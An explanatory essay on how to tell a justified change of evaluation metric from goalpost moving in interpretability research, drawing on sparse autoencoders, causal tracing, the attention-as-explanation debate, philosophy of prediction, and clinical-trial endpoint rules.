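# When a change of metric is justified in interpretability research, and when it is moving the goalposts

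## What interpretability research measures and why its metrics are disputed

Interpretability research studies what happens inside AI models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, the field's best-known branch, as the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. Engineers choose how a model learns but not what it learns, so the finished model is a very large collection of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers build methods for making sense of those numbers, and they judge whether a method works by using metrics, which are rules for turning the outcome of a test into a score.

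Many arguments in interpretability research are about metrics. When a method does badly on a test, its defenders often reply, sometimes correctly, that the test measured the wrong thing.

### Activations and the methods for reading them

As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is called a neuron. Neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that models store more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts must share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, still treats this as a hypothesis for large models. Because neurons are hard to interpret, researchers have moved to studying features, which are patterns in the activations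 that each correspond to one concept. These patterns are usually directions in the space of possible activations.

The simplest tool for finding such a direction is a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a given property, such as whether a name in the text belongs to a basketball player. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and uses the total to decide whether the property is present. Training it requires labeled examples, so researchers must know beforehand which property to look for. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

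A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a separate network that takes in the activations x, rewrites them as a list z of units called latents, and rebuilds from z an approximation x̂ of what came in. The list z is usually several times longer than x, but on any given input nearly all its entries are zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a standard form of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

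loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. The second term adds up the sizes of the latents, and the number λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. The idea is that any one sentence involves only a few of all possible concepts, so a code with few active entries may end up with one concept per entry. It often does, and researchers have found latents for Arabic text, for the Byzantine Empire and, in an SAE trained on congressional speeches, for people named Katie or Kathryn. But no term in the loss measures whether a latent matches a concept, and much of the dispute over SAEs starts from this.

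Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to change its output. Researchers usually add a multiple of one direction to the activations. That direction may come from a probe, an SAE latent, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. The AI company Anthropic steered a chatbot along a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot then mentioned the bridge in its answers regardless of the question.

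Other researchers look for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out one task in the network. The textbook example is completing a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer model, one component copies information about each token to the position after it, and a second, the induction head, uses that information to find the token that followed B the last time. Researchers test such explanations by intervening on the network. Ablation disables a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero. Patching replaces a component's activations with those from a different run. For example, one run might use the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" and another "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If copying one component's activations from the second run into the first changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that component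 carries information about the location.

### Three families of metric

Proxy metrics are the easiest to compute, and they stand in for the goal. For SAEs, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses a typical set: the average number of active latents per input, the fraction of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains, and the "loss recovered". To compute loss recovered, researchers replace the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs the activations perfectly scores 100%.

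The share of loss an SAE recovers depends on the reference point. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 10 when zeros replace them. The SAE has recovered (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0), or 95%. Barez and colleagues also allow the average activation as the reference point instead of zeros. If the model's loss with average activations is 4, the same SAE recovers (4 − 2.4) / (4 − 2.0), or 80%. Both numbers are correct, but a paper that reports only one can leave quite a different impression from a paper that reports only the other.

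Automated interpretability scores are also proxies. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes how they work in SAEBench, the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. One language model reads examples for a latent and writes a short label. A second model uses the label to predict whether the latent will be active on unseen text, and the score reflects how often the prediction is right. This measures how well words can capture when a latent is active, but a latent with a clear label can still have no effect on what the model does.

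Causal metrics address that weakness by scoring an explanation on what happens under intervention. They measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produces the behavior. Barez and colleagues define two scores that most circuit work uses in some form. Necessity is the share of the model's performance that disappears when researchers ablate the circuit. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else. If a model completes 90% of repeated sequences correctly, 18% with the circuit ablated, and 63% with only the circuit intact, necessity is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8, and sufficiency is 63/90, or 0.7.

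The formula does not establish whether a score of 0.7 is good, and Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds of this kind may lack any theoretical grounding. A low necessity score is also hard to interpret because models often have redundant pathways. A circuit that normally performs the task may look unnecessary because another part of the network takes over when it is removed.

The third family consists of downstream tasks, which one can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as detecting harmful requests. A score on these tasks means almost nothing without a baseline, a simpler or standard method that researchers run on the same task. If a detector built on SAE latents catches 90% of harmful requests at a given rate of false alarms, it is an improvement over a linear probe that catches 70% at the same rate, but not over one that catches 95%. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*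 (2025) ranks fair comparison with relevant baselines on real-world tasks as the highest standard of evaluation, and SAEs have had their worst results in such comparisons. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers leave the baselines out.

People use the label "downstream" loosely. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) applies it to sparse probing, in which researchers train a classifier on only a handful of SAE latents. Anyone might want texts sorted by language or profession, but limiting the classifier to a few latents makes sense only to someone who already cares whether single latents match single concepts. A good score is therefore partly evidence of usefulness and partly another proxy.

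### Why a bad score settles so little

Interpretability research has no equivalent of the labeled test images used to check an image classifier's answers. As Chanin notes, the "true features" of a language model are unknown, so nobody can directly check how well an SAE has learned them. The field therefore relies on proxies.

Researchers can check an SAE against the correct answers when they build the test data from known features. SynthSAEBench-16k, a test bed that Chanin uses, generates artificial activations by mixing 16,384 known directions. Researchers train an SAE on the mixtures without giving it the directions, then measure how closely its latents match them. However, the artificial directions have no meaning in any language, so researchers cannot compute automated interpretability scores for them. A good result also carries over to a real model only to the extent that the real features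 resemble the artificial ones, and nobody knows how closely they do.

With real models, a failure has at least two possible explanations. Suppose a researcher searches an SAE for a latent that tracks deception and finds none. The model may have such a feature that the SAE missed, or it may not represent deception as one direction, in which case the SAE was accurate. Critics of SAEs can attribute every such failure to the SAE, and defenders can attribute it to how the model represents the concept, without either side contradicting the data.

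Good scores can also mislead. Imagine an SAE with one latent for animals and another for dogs. Both should be active on a sentence about a dog, but the sparsity term is smaller if only the dog latent fires and also carries the "animal" part of the signal. Training can therefore produce an animal latent that does not fire on dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, and *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* lists it among the signs that optimizing only for sparsity and reconstruction may not yield natural features. So it is reasonable to argue that a proxy metric is wrong, and Chanin's own tests suggest that two metrics in SAEBench are.

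Causal evidence can rule out some explanations, but it doesn't always leave only one. Barez and colleagues describe research on small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Toy networks like these provide about the best evidence available. One team published an account of the algorithm in 2023. In 2024 a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and offered a framework that covered the two.

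Disputes over metrics stem from a disagreement about what the metrics are for. The property a metric is meant to measure is called its construct, and researchers do not share one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as a search for the one true algorithm that explains a network, and contrasts this with a growing push for explanations that are useful for a specific purpose. A researcher who wants the true algorithm can consider it irrelevant that a linear probe outperformed their method, while one who wants a working detector can consider a high faithfulness score irrelevant. Each has a reason to dismiss the other's metric before seeing any results, though I would not call either of them dishonest.

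### Goalpost moving and warranted metric change

In research, moving the goalposts means replacing a standard because of an unwelcome result, with no independent reason for the new one. A change of metric is justified when the reasons for it don't depend on who gains from it.

A justified change of metric and moving the goalposts can look identical from the outside. Both often begin when someone gets a bad result and goes back to examine the test, and few people examine a test that closely after passing it. Disappointment is not evidence of bad faith, and it doesn't make a flaw in the test any less real. When SAEs lost to simple baselines at detecting and steering known concepts, Peng and colleagues replied that the strength of SAEs lies in discovering unknown ones. Readers can't tell which kind of change this is from the form of the reply, so they have to examine the grounds for it.

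Critics can also move the goalposts when a method succeeds. Suppose a skeptic demanded that SAEs beat a linear probe, saw them do it, and then said that only performance against determined attackers counts. The skeptic would need to justify the new standard on grounds independent of that result, just as a defender would when changing metrics after a failure.

A reader judging such a dispute can make two errors. The first is to excuse a failed method, so that work on it continues and, in safety applications, somebody may come to rely on a monitor that does not work. The second is to discard a good method because of a bad test. Chanin describes how both happen in SAE design, where researchers build on whichever variant won the last comparison. If the proxy is unreliable, they put effort into changes that only look better and miss real improvements. No blanket rule avoids both errors, because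 if the field accepted every change of metric, no method could fail, and if it refused every change, it would be stuck with its first metrics.

Three criteria help to distinguish a justified change of metric from moving the goalposts. The first is that researchers should choose the new metric before they know the results they will judge by it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, gives the reason: a claim that misses a numerical bar set before the analysis "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

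The second criterion is an independent argument for the new metric, one that would hold even if the favored method had scored badly on it. Feature absorption provides such an argument against relying on sparsity and reconstruction alone, because it applies to every SAE trained to optimize those two things, whoever built it.

The third is that the method must be able to fail on the new metric, so the metric's proponents should be able to name a result they would accept as a failure. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) makes the same demand of interpretability claims in general, because people who want to use an explanation to repair a model need to be able to find out if it is wrong.

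## Identify what was changed: the metric, the threshold, the method or the claim

The criteria for a justified change of metric apply only once it is clear that the metric changed. Researchers responding to a bad result may instead change the threshold, the method, the claim or the goal, and they often change two of these together. Anyone judging the change should therefore start by finding out who made the original claim, when, and what result they predicted. They should look in the paper where the claim first appeared, because summaries written during a dispute tend to restate it in a form that suits one side.

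Some claims include a test. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) reports that language models store facts in certain layers, and offers as confirmation the finding that edits to those layers work best. Other claims make no specific prediction. Before 2019, researchers who built text classifiers often presented attention weights, the numbers by which a model weighs the words of its input, as explanations of its decisions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a typical sentence from 2016: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". No experiment can contradict that sentence until somebody decides what an explanation must do, so critics have to supply a prediction themselves. Defenders of the claim may fairly reject that prediction, but then they should offer their own.

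The judge should also write down how strong the claim was. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging such findings, describes how claims get stronger within a single paper. Researchers find that certain attention heads (components that move information between words) affect an output. They name them "name-mover heads", which already implies a procedure, and then write that the model "computes" the solution to a problem. If a later experiment contradicts the strong claim, its defenders can defend the weak one instead, since the paper made both.

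### The Duhem problem

Researchers never test a theory by itself. To get from the theory to a number, they must also assume that their code does what they intended, that the metric measures what the theory is about, and that the data suit the question. Call these assumptions T (theory), I (implementation), M (metric) and D (data). A failed test then supports only this much:

If T, I, M and D are all true, the test gives result P. The test did not give P, so at least one of T, I, M and D is false.

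When a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't identify which assumption was false, so "the metric was wrong" is always a possible reply. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in 1906.

Researchers who blame a metric for a bad result should give readers a separate test of that explanation, as two cases from astronomy show. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where the calculations put it. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and Urbain Le Verrier, who had done one of the Neptune calculations, again proposed an unknown planet. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Astronomers could tell that an unknown planet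 was the right explanation for Uranus and the wrong one for Mercury because they could look for each planet with a telescope.

### Five replies to a failed test

Suppose a team claims that its method finds the words a classifier relied on. The team predicts a correlation of at least 0.6 between the method's score for each word and the effect of deleting that word. The correlation turns out to be 0.3.

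The team may keep the claim and propose a new metric, arguing that deletion leaves garbled text unlike anything the classifier saw in training. To justify the change, the team has to show that deletion is a bad measure for every method, including rival ones, and it should keep reporting the old score next to the new one.

A team may keep the metric and say that a score of 0.3 is high enough. This is not absurd, since few thresholds have a deep justification, but a new threshold needs a reference point from outside the dispute, such as how well two established methods agree with each other. It also has to apply to everyone, so if the team earlier dismissed a competitor for scoring 0.35, it must now accept that competitor.

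Fixing the method and rerunning the same test is the least suspect change, because the standard stays the same. SAE researchers did this when they changed how they choose latents for steering. The team still has to report that the first version failed, and it should tune the baselines as carefully as its own method. It should also use fresh data, because a team that tries twenty fixes on the same texts will probably find one that passes by luck.

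A team that adopts a new goal stops trying to answer the original question. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its goal in this way when it turned from complete reverse engineering toward practical usefulness. The team in the example might say that its highlighted words help users catch the classifier's mistakes, whatever the classifier relied on. That may well be a better goal, but the team should tell readers plainly that it never reached the old one and give evidence that it is reaching the new one.

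The remaining reply is to narrow the claim and say that the method finds the right words, but only in short texts. This is a concession, because the broad claim implied the narrow one and the team is giving up the rest. Conceding is often right, but it causes trouble when the team presents the narrow claim as what it meant all along, because other people go on citing the broad one. A judge can prevent this by recording the old claim, the result that refuted it, and the new claim, with dates.

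A narrowly worded claim is not a retreat if researchers chose the wording before the test. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* recommends writing "a circuit faithful to" a behavior under a named procedure, where many papers write "the circuit". It also gives the example of an attention head whose "main role" researchers described as copy suppression, which roughly means stopping the model from repeating earlier words. Their evidence covered 76.9% of a curated set of prompts. The guide recommends reporting that figure and saying that the other 23% remain unexplained.

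### Attention weights as explanations

The classifiers in this dispute were mostly recurrent networks, which read a text in order and produce a vector for each word that also reflects the words around it. An attention layer gives each vector a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the model predicts from the weighted sum. Researchers colored the words of a text by weight, and readers took the bright words to be responsible for the prediction. Wallace and Sarah Wiegreffe, who soon answered him, had each co-written a paper that presented attention as a source of interpretability.

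Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked words by attention and by gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Average τ ranged from −0.02 to 0.49 across their datasets. In a simpler model that processes each word without its context, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. The metric could evidently give high scores, so the low ones are harder to attribute to the metric itself. Jain and Wallace still did not treat gradients as ground truth, and they said that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

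They also reasoned that different weights should lead to a different prediction. For each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the model's own while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative movie review, the model's attention fell on "waste", but weights that put it on "was" instead gave the same prediction. They found such alternatives for a large share of texts. The main exception was hospital records of patients with diabetes, probably because a few telltale words determine the prediction in those cases.

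Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed the search for alternative weights. They found the correlation results convincing and did not challenge them, so half of the case against attention would remain even if their objection were entirely right. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and then picked new ones separately for every text. An average movie review in the data has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 numbers to keep one output unchanged, and it would be surprising if it failed. This objection concerns how much freedom the search has, so it would be just as good if attention had passed the test.

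Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. One replaces the learned weights with equal weights, to see whether the model needs attention at all. The classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. They excluded both news datasets, reasoning that attention can't explain much where the model doesn't need it. The principle is sound, but they applied it loosely. They excluded the second news dataset, where F1 fell by 0.008, and kept SST, a set of movie-review sentences, where it fell by 0.009 and which they called borderline.

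Another test retrains the classifier from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies by chance. It varied a good deal for patients without diabetes, so the alternative weights found there are less impressive. A third test trains a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. The copies classified about as well as the originals, and their attention differed by 0.4 to 0.5 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69. These attention weights were less extreme than the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found.

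The last test hands the weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and measures whether they help it. The scores are F1:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
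| From the trained second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, and the second model's weights were much worse on three of them. This is decent evidence that trained attention captures some information about which words matter, but it doesn't show that the original model made its decision because of those words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply tests the same claim with a new metric. The metric is fair, because they built an adversary that could succeed and reported that it did. The reply also makes a narrower claim, that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", and they write that their results should worry anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". Anyone who once colored words by attention weight to show what caused a prediction, and who now cites the "an explanation" argument, has given up the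 original claim.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) applies a less demanding standard than Jain and Wallace did in the same year. It tests only whether the weights reflect the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, which may already mix information from several words. This difference between two teams is not goalpost moving, which requires the same person or team to accept one standard, see the result, and then switch to another.

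Since then, many researchers have repaired the method. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists sparser attention, extra training objectives, and corrections for the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) proposes another repair. None of these repairs supports the original claim about plain weights in the models that Jain and Wallace tested. The narrower claim is still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a court case, repeats the "an explanation" argument and then removes the sentences with the most attention to see whether the prediction changes. The dispute has roughly settled on the view that nobody can assume attention weights explain a model's decisions, and that people who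 want to use them have to test them in their own model.

### Localization and editing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* uses causal tracing, a form of patching, to find where a model stores a fact. Researchers run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" once as it is and once with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", which ruins the answer. Then they patch activations from the clean run into the noisy one, at one layer or a few neighboring layers, and measure how much of the answer comes back:

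tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

Here P is the probability of the correct answer. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 on the clean prompt and 0.001 on the noisy one. If restoring a layer raised the noisy prompt's probability to 0.5, that layer's tracing effect would be 0.54.

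The strongest effects appeared in the early and middle layers, in blocks called MLPs that process each token separately. The 2022 team also built an editing method, ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP. To confirm that the facts were stored where tracing indicated, they edited at various layers and found that, on average, edits worked best in about the same places. So the team itself chose edit success as a measure of its localization claim.

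Hase and colleagues tested, fact by fact, whether tracing predicts edit success. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Tracing also added little when the layer left more variation unexplained. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, the layer explained only 58.5% on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. This wider comparison matters because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer but the last, which could have left little variation for tracing to predict.

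This result refutes the claim that tracing shows which layer to edit, at least for the models and methods Hase and colleagues tried. It refutes the localization claim only if we also assume that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues gave up that assumption. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, and still think that tracing reveals where activations carry factual information.

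The critics thus supplied this defense of the localization claim themselves. If edit success is the wrong measure of localization, neither the failure that Hase and colleagues found nor the 2022 team's confirmation is evidence for or against the claim.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give separate evidence that edit success is a poor measure of localization. They tested the claim that 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads encode truthfulness. With the original steering method, changing those 16 heads made answers more truthful than changing 16 random ones, and the difference was far beyond chance (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Then they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random heads now often did as well as the chosen ones, and both gave results close to those of retraining the whole model. They also tried 24 heads one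 at a time, and five of them were each enough alone. The Duhem problem applies to successes as well, because the first result had seemed to confirm the theory but depended on a weak steering method. The study concerns truthfulness and attention heads, so it carries over to facts and MLPs only by analogy.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) changed both the method and the metric, making the test of edit success stricter. The researchers used probes to see where information about an athlete's sport appears in a model, and so located the layers where the model looks it up. They edited only those layers, then retrained the edited model on the true answers for half of the athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly erased facts came back when they used causal tracing to choose what to edit, compared with about 20% when they used their own method.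 The comparison is informative because they tested both methods with the new metric. However, this relearning test separated the methods on only one of their tasks, and it still measures where editing works best, which may not be where the model stores the fact.

More recent results on tracing are mixed. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing with two other ways of locating facts, in models that generate text by filling in blanks. All three methods gave similar rankings of which layers matter, with rank correlations of 0.90 or more between tracing and each of the others. The correlation between tracing and edit success was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20 depending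 on how the prompt was worded. These few examples are weak evidence against the idea that tracing can pin a fact to a single layer.

Researchers now rely less on the claim that causal tracing shows where to edit, but some still use it. Park and Jo choose their layers by trying them out, and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses gradients instead, citing the weak correlation between tracing results and edit success. *Moir* (2026) still uses causal tracing to justify its choice of layers.

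The localization claim remains open, though a better metric for it may be coming. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that checking one localization method against another only measures whether they agree. It instead chooses which parameters will hold a piece of knowledge before the model sees the data, so the right answer is known in advance. Failure on this test counts strongly against a method, but success only shows that the method can find knowledge deliberately put in one place. It is still unclear whether ordinary training stores facts in one place at all.

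## Check the timing: was the metric chosen before the results were known?

When a metric has changed, a reader should find out what the researchers knew about the results when they chose the new one. A team that has computed ten scores can publish only the most flattering one, and its paper will look just like the paper of a team that chose the same metric before seeing any results. The same score is much weaker evidence when it is the best of ten.

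### How selection weakens a good score

Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of passing any one metric, through noise or through some quirk of the metric. It fails all of ten independent metrics with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so it passes at least one with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If a method does nothing, each metric may still show a significant improvement by chance. When that chance is 5% per metric and the metrics are independent, a team that tries ten and reports the best has about a 40% chance of getting a positive result to publish.

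A pass is evidence for a method only to the extent that useful methods pass more often than useless ones. Say a useful method passes any given metric 80% of the time, a figure statisticians call the power of the test. Dividing one chance by the other gives the strength of the evidence:

| What the method passed | Chance if useful | Chance if useless | Evidence for "useful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric, fixed in advance | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 to 1 |
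| At least one of three | 0.99 | 0.14 | 7 to 1 |
| At least one of ten | almost 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 to 1 |

A reader who initially gives the method a 20% chance of being useful should raise that to 80% if it passes on the metric fixed in advance, but only to 38% if it passes on the best of ten metrics.

Real metrics are rarely independent, and correlation between them reduces the penalty for choosing among them. If ten metrics all measured the same thing, a pass would still be 16-to-1 evidence. If they overlapped enough to behave like three independent metrics, it would be about 7 to 1. For SAEs, variance explained and loss recovered both reward accurate reconstruction, so reporting the better of the two is a fairly minor fault. But correlation also means that a team that has seen one of these scores can guess the other, so it can no longer choose between them blind.

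Papers often leave out the number a reader most needs, which is how many metrics the team computed. If the team had reported all ten and the method had passed only one, the result would favor "useless" over "useful" by about 77,000 to 1 under the same assumptions, because a useful method should pass around eight. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, since it depends on the metrics being fully independent. But a single pass that looks like mild support can be strong evidence against the method once the failures are reported.

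The count should include metrics that share a name. *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation* (Evans, 2007) gives the example of a drug trial whose planned outcome is "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells. That could mean the count at week 24, the change since the start, a doubling, or a rise of at least 50 cells. Researchers who look at all four can report whichever came out best. "Loss recovered" has the same problem, because researchers can choose the reference point.

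### Does the date itself matter?

The arithmetic counts against metrics selected for their results, but a metric chosen late may not have been selected that way. Philosophers have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether it matters that a prediction came before the result (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). William Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes impress only the "ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some reason for it besides the data, and that this reason makes the hypothesis stronger, whereas a mere guess gains nothing from being made early.

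Keynes's objection holds when a team publishes all ten scores, because readers can see every result and it makes little difference which metric the team named first. If the team publishes only one score, readers have to guess the rest, so it matters whether the team chose the metric before seeing the results.

The best case for checking the timing is a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses, reports the results, and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last toss, because that person is far more likely to have a reliable way of predicting the coin than to have made 99 lucky guesses. The timing matters here because it is evidence of how each person arrived at the forecast.

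Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, judged whole research programs by what their changes lead to. Each program has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters protect and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Adjusting the belt is normal, because all programs face results they cannot explain. A program is progressive if its changes lead to the discovery of new facts, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. It is degenerating if its supporters only invent explanations for facts already known.

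In a dispute over metrics, the belt includes the assumption that the old metric was sound. The team in the previous section found that its word-importance scores correlated at only 0.3 with the effect of deleting words, and blamed the garbled text that deletion leaves behind. If that explanation is right, replacing each word with a plausible alternative should raise the correlation, both for the team's method and for good rival methods. Nobody has checked this yet. The change of metric is progressive if the team tests these predictions and they hold, and degenerating if the team uses the explanation only to dismiss the low correlation.

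Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young research programs, which may need decades to succeed, and he thought it honest to stay with a degenerating one as long as the record stays public. That is sensible advice about what to work on, but it is less useful to someone who must decide this month whether to rely on a monitor, because Lakatos sets no deadline for abandoning a program, and a degenerating one can always recover.

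The philosopher John Worrall denies in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. On his account, a theory usually has a core claim and some values that only data can supply. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands support the completed theory only if there is already independent evidence that light is a wave, and they provide no evidence for that core claim. If the same wavelength then correctly predicts the result of a different experiment, that result supports both the wavelength and the core claim.

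An old result can therefore be excellent evidence if nobody needed it to build the theory. Mercury's orbit was already well known by 1915, but it counted heavily in Einstein's favor because he had not adjusted his theory to fit it.

The claim "this method is good for something important" also leaves the use unspecified. If researchers choose the use by looking for a metric that the method passes, the pass can show where the method is useful only if we assume it is useful somewhere, so it cannot show that the method is useful at all.

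One objection to this approach is that it makes the strength of evidence depend on a researcher's private thoughts. Worrall replies that what matters is whether researchers needed the result to construct the theory, which others can check by trying to derive the theory without it. For a metric, others can ask whether the original claim alone would have led them to choose it. Researchers are poor judges of this in their own case, since a patch that seems natural to its author can seem contrived to colleagues. It is therefore still worth knowing when the metric was chosen, since the date is indirect evidence of the researcher's motive and is easier to check.

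### What "before" means when results are public

Worrall's test suggests counting a metric as chosen "before" the results if, at the time, the team did not know and could not easily have worked out how its favored method compares with rivals on that metric. This is better than requiring the metric to predate all relevant results, which would disqualify nearly every new metric. Interpretability researchers work on shared models and publish quickly, so by the time anyone proposes a metric, another group has usually published results that bear on it.

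Under this rule, knowing that the method failed the old metric does not disqualify the new one. Wiegreffe and Pinter had read Jain and Wallace's results when they designed their own tests of attention, but they could not tell from those results how a trained adversary would do. The team breaks the rule if it chooses the metric after running a quick pilot or after seeing scores on a closely related metric.

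When another group has already published scores on the new metric, readers should assume that those scores influenced the choice. The proposal may still be good, but only results on models, data or concepts that nobody had yet scored can test it. Readers can reasonably make an exception when people with no stake in the method had already made the metric standard for that purpose, because the team then had little freedom to choose.

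### How clinical trials handle a change of outcome

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for longer and with more at stake. A trial's primary outcome is the metric used to judge whether the treatment worked, and researchers are supposed to name it before they start. Evans accepts that they may sometimes change it midway, provided the decision is independent of the trial's own data. He wants reviewers to ask where the new information came from, whether anyone had looked at interim results, and who made the decision. He considers the last question the most important. Sponsors and investigators may be the wrong people to decide even if no one has run an analysis, because a doctor who watches patients improve forms an impression of the results.

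Evans describes a trial of two cholesterol-lowering treatments after heart surgery in which the researchers began without having chosen a primary outcome. He does not recommend this, but they could safely wait because the outcome would come from artery scans taken five years after each patient entered. That gave them years to choose before any results existed.

A trial's own data can sometimes justify a change if they do not reveal which treatment is ahead. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* describes CAPRICORN, a trial of a heart drug whose primary outcome was death from any cause. Fewer patients were dying overall than the researchers had expected, so the trial was too small to give an answer. They added a combined outcome of death or admission to hospital for heart problems, and split the permitted 5% chance of a false positive, giving 4.5% to the new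 outcome and 0.5% to the old. In a leukemia trial, by contrast, researchers replaced the primary outcome afterwards and cited the low response rate in one of the two treatment groups, which came from the comparison the trial was meant to make.

Interpretability researchers can use the same distinction. A team has a good reason to drop a metric if every method scores above 96% on it, because the metric can't separate good methods from bad. Dropping it because the team's own method came last isn't justified, since that result only shows how the methods rank.

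Another safeguard is to write down in advance when a change will be allowed. The ISCHEMIA heart trial drew criticism for broadening its primary outcome 11 months before its expected end. According to *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial*, the 2012 protocol already allowed an independent panel to change the outcome if events across both groups were rarer than expected. But the full protocol appeared on the public registry only in February 2018, a month after the change, so outsiders could not have known about the rule.

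Hundreds of medical journals endorse CONSORT, the usual guideline for reporting trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* sets out the current version, which permits changes but requires researchers to declare and explain any important change made after the trial began, including the addition of outcomes they had not specified. They should also say when they made the change. The paper describes changes based on unblinded data, which show who received which treatment, as "much more problematic".

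Researchers often ignore the rule. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading journals published over six weeks in 2015 against the plans filed before each trial began. It counted a switch as correct reporting if the paper declared it, and still found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials. About a quarter of the planned primary outcomes did not appear as primary outcomes in the published papers. The papers also declared only 13.7% of the new outcomes they added, leaving 365 undeclared, more than five per trial.

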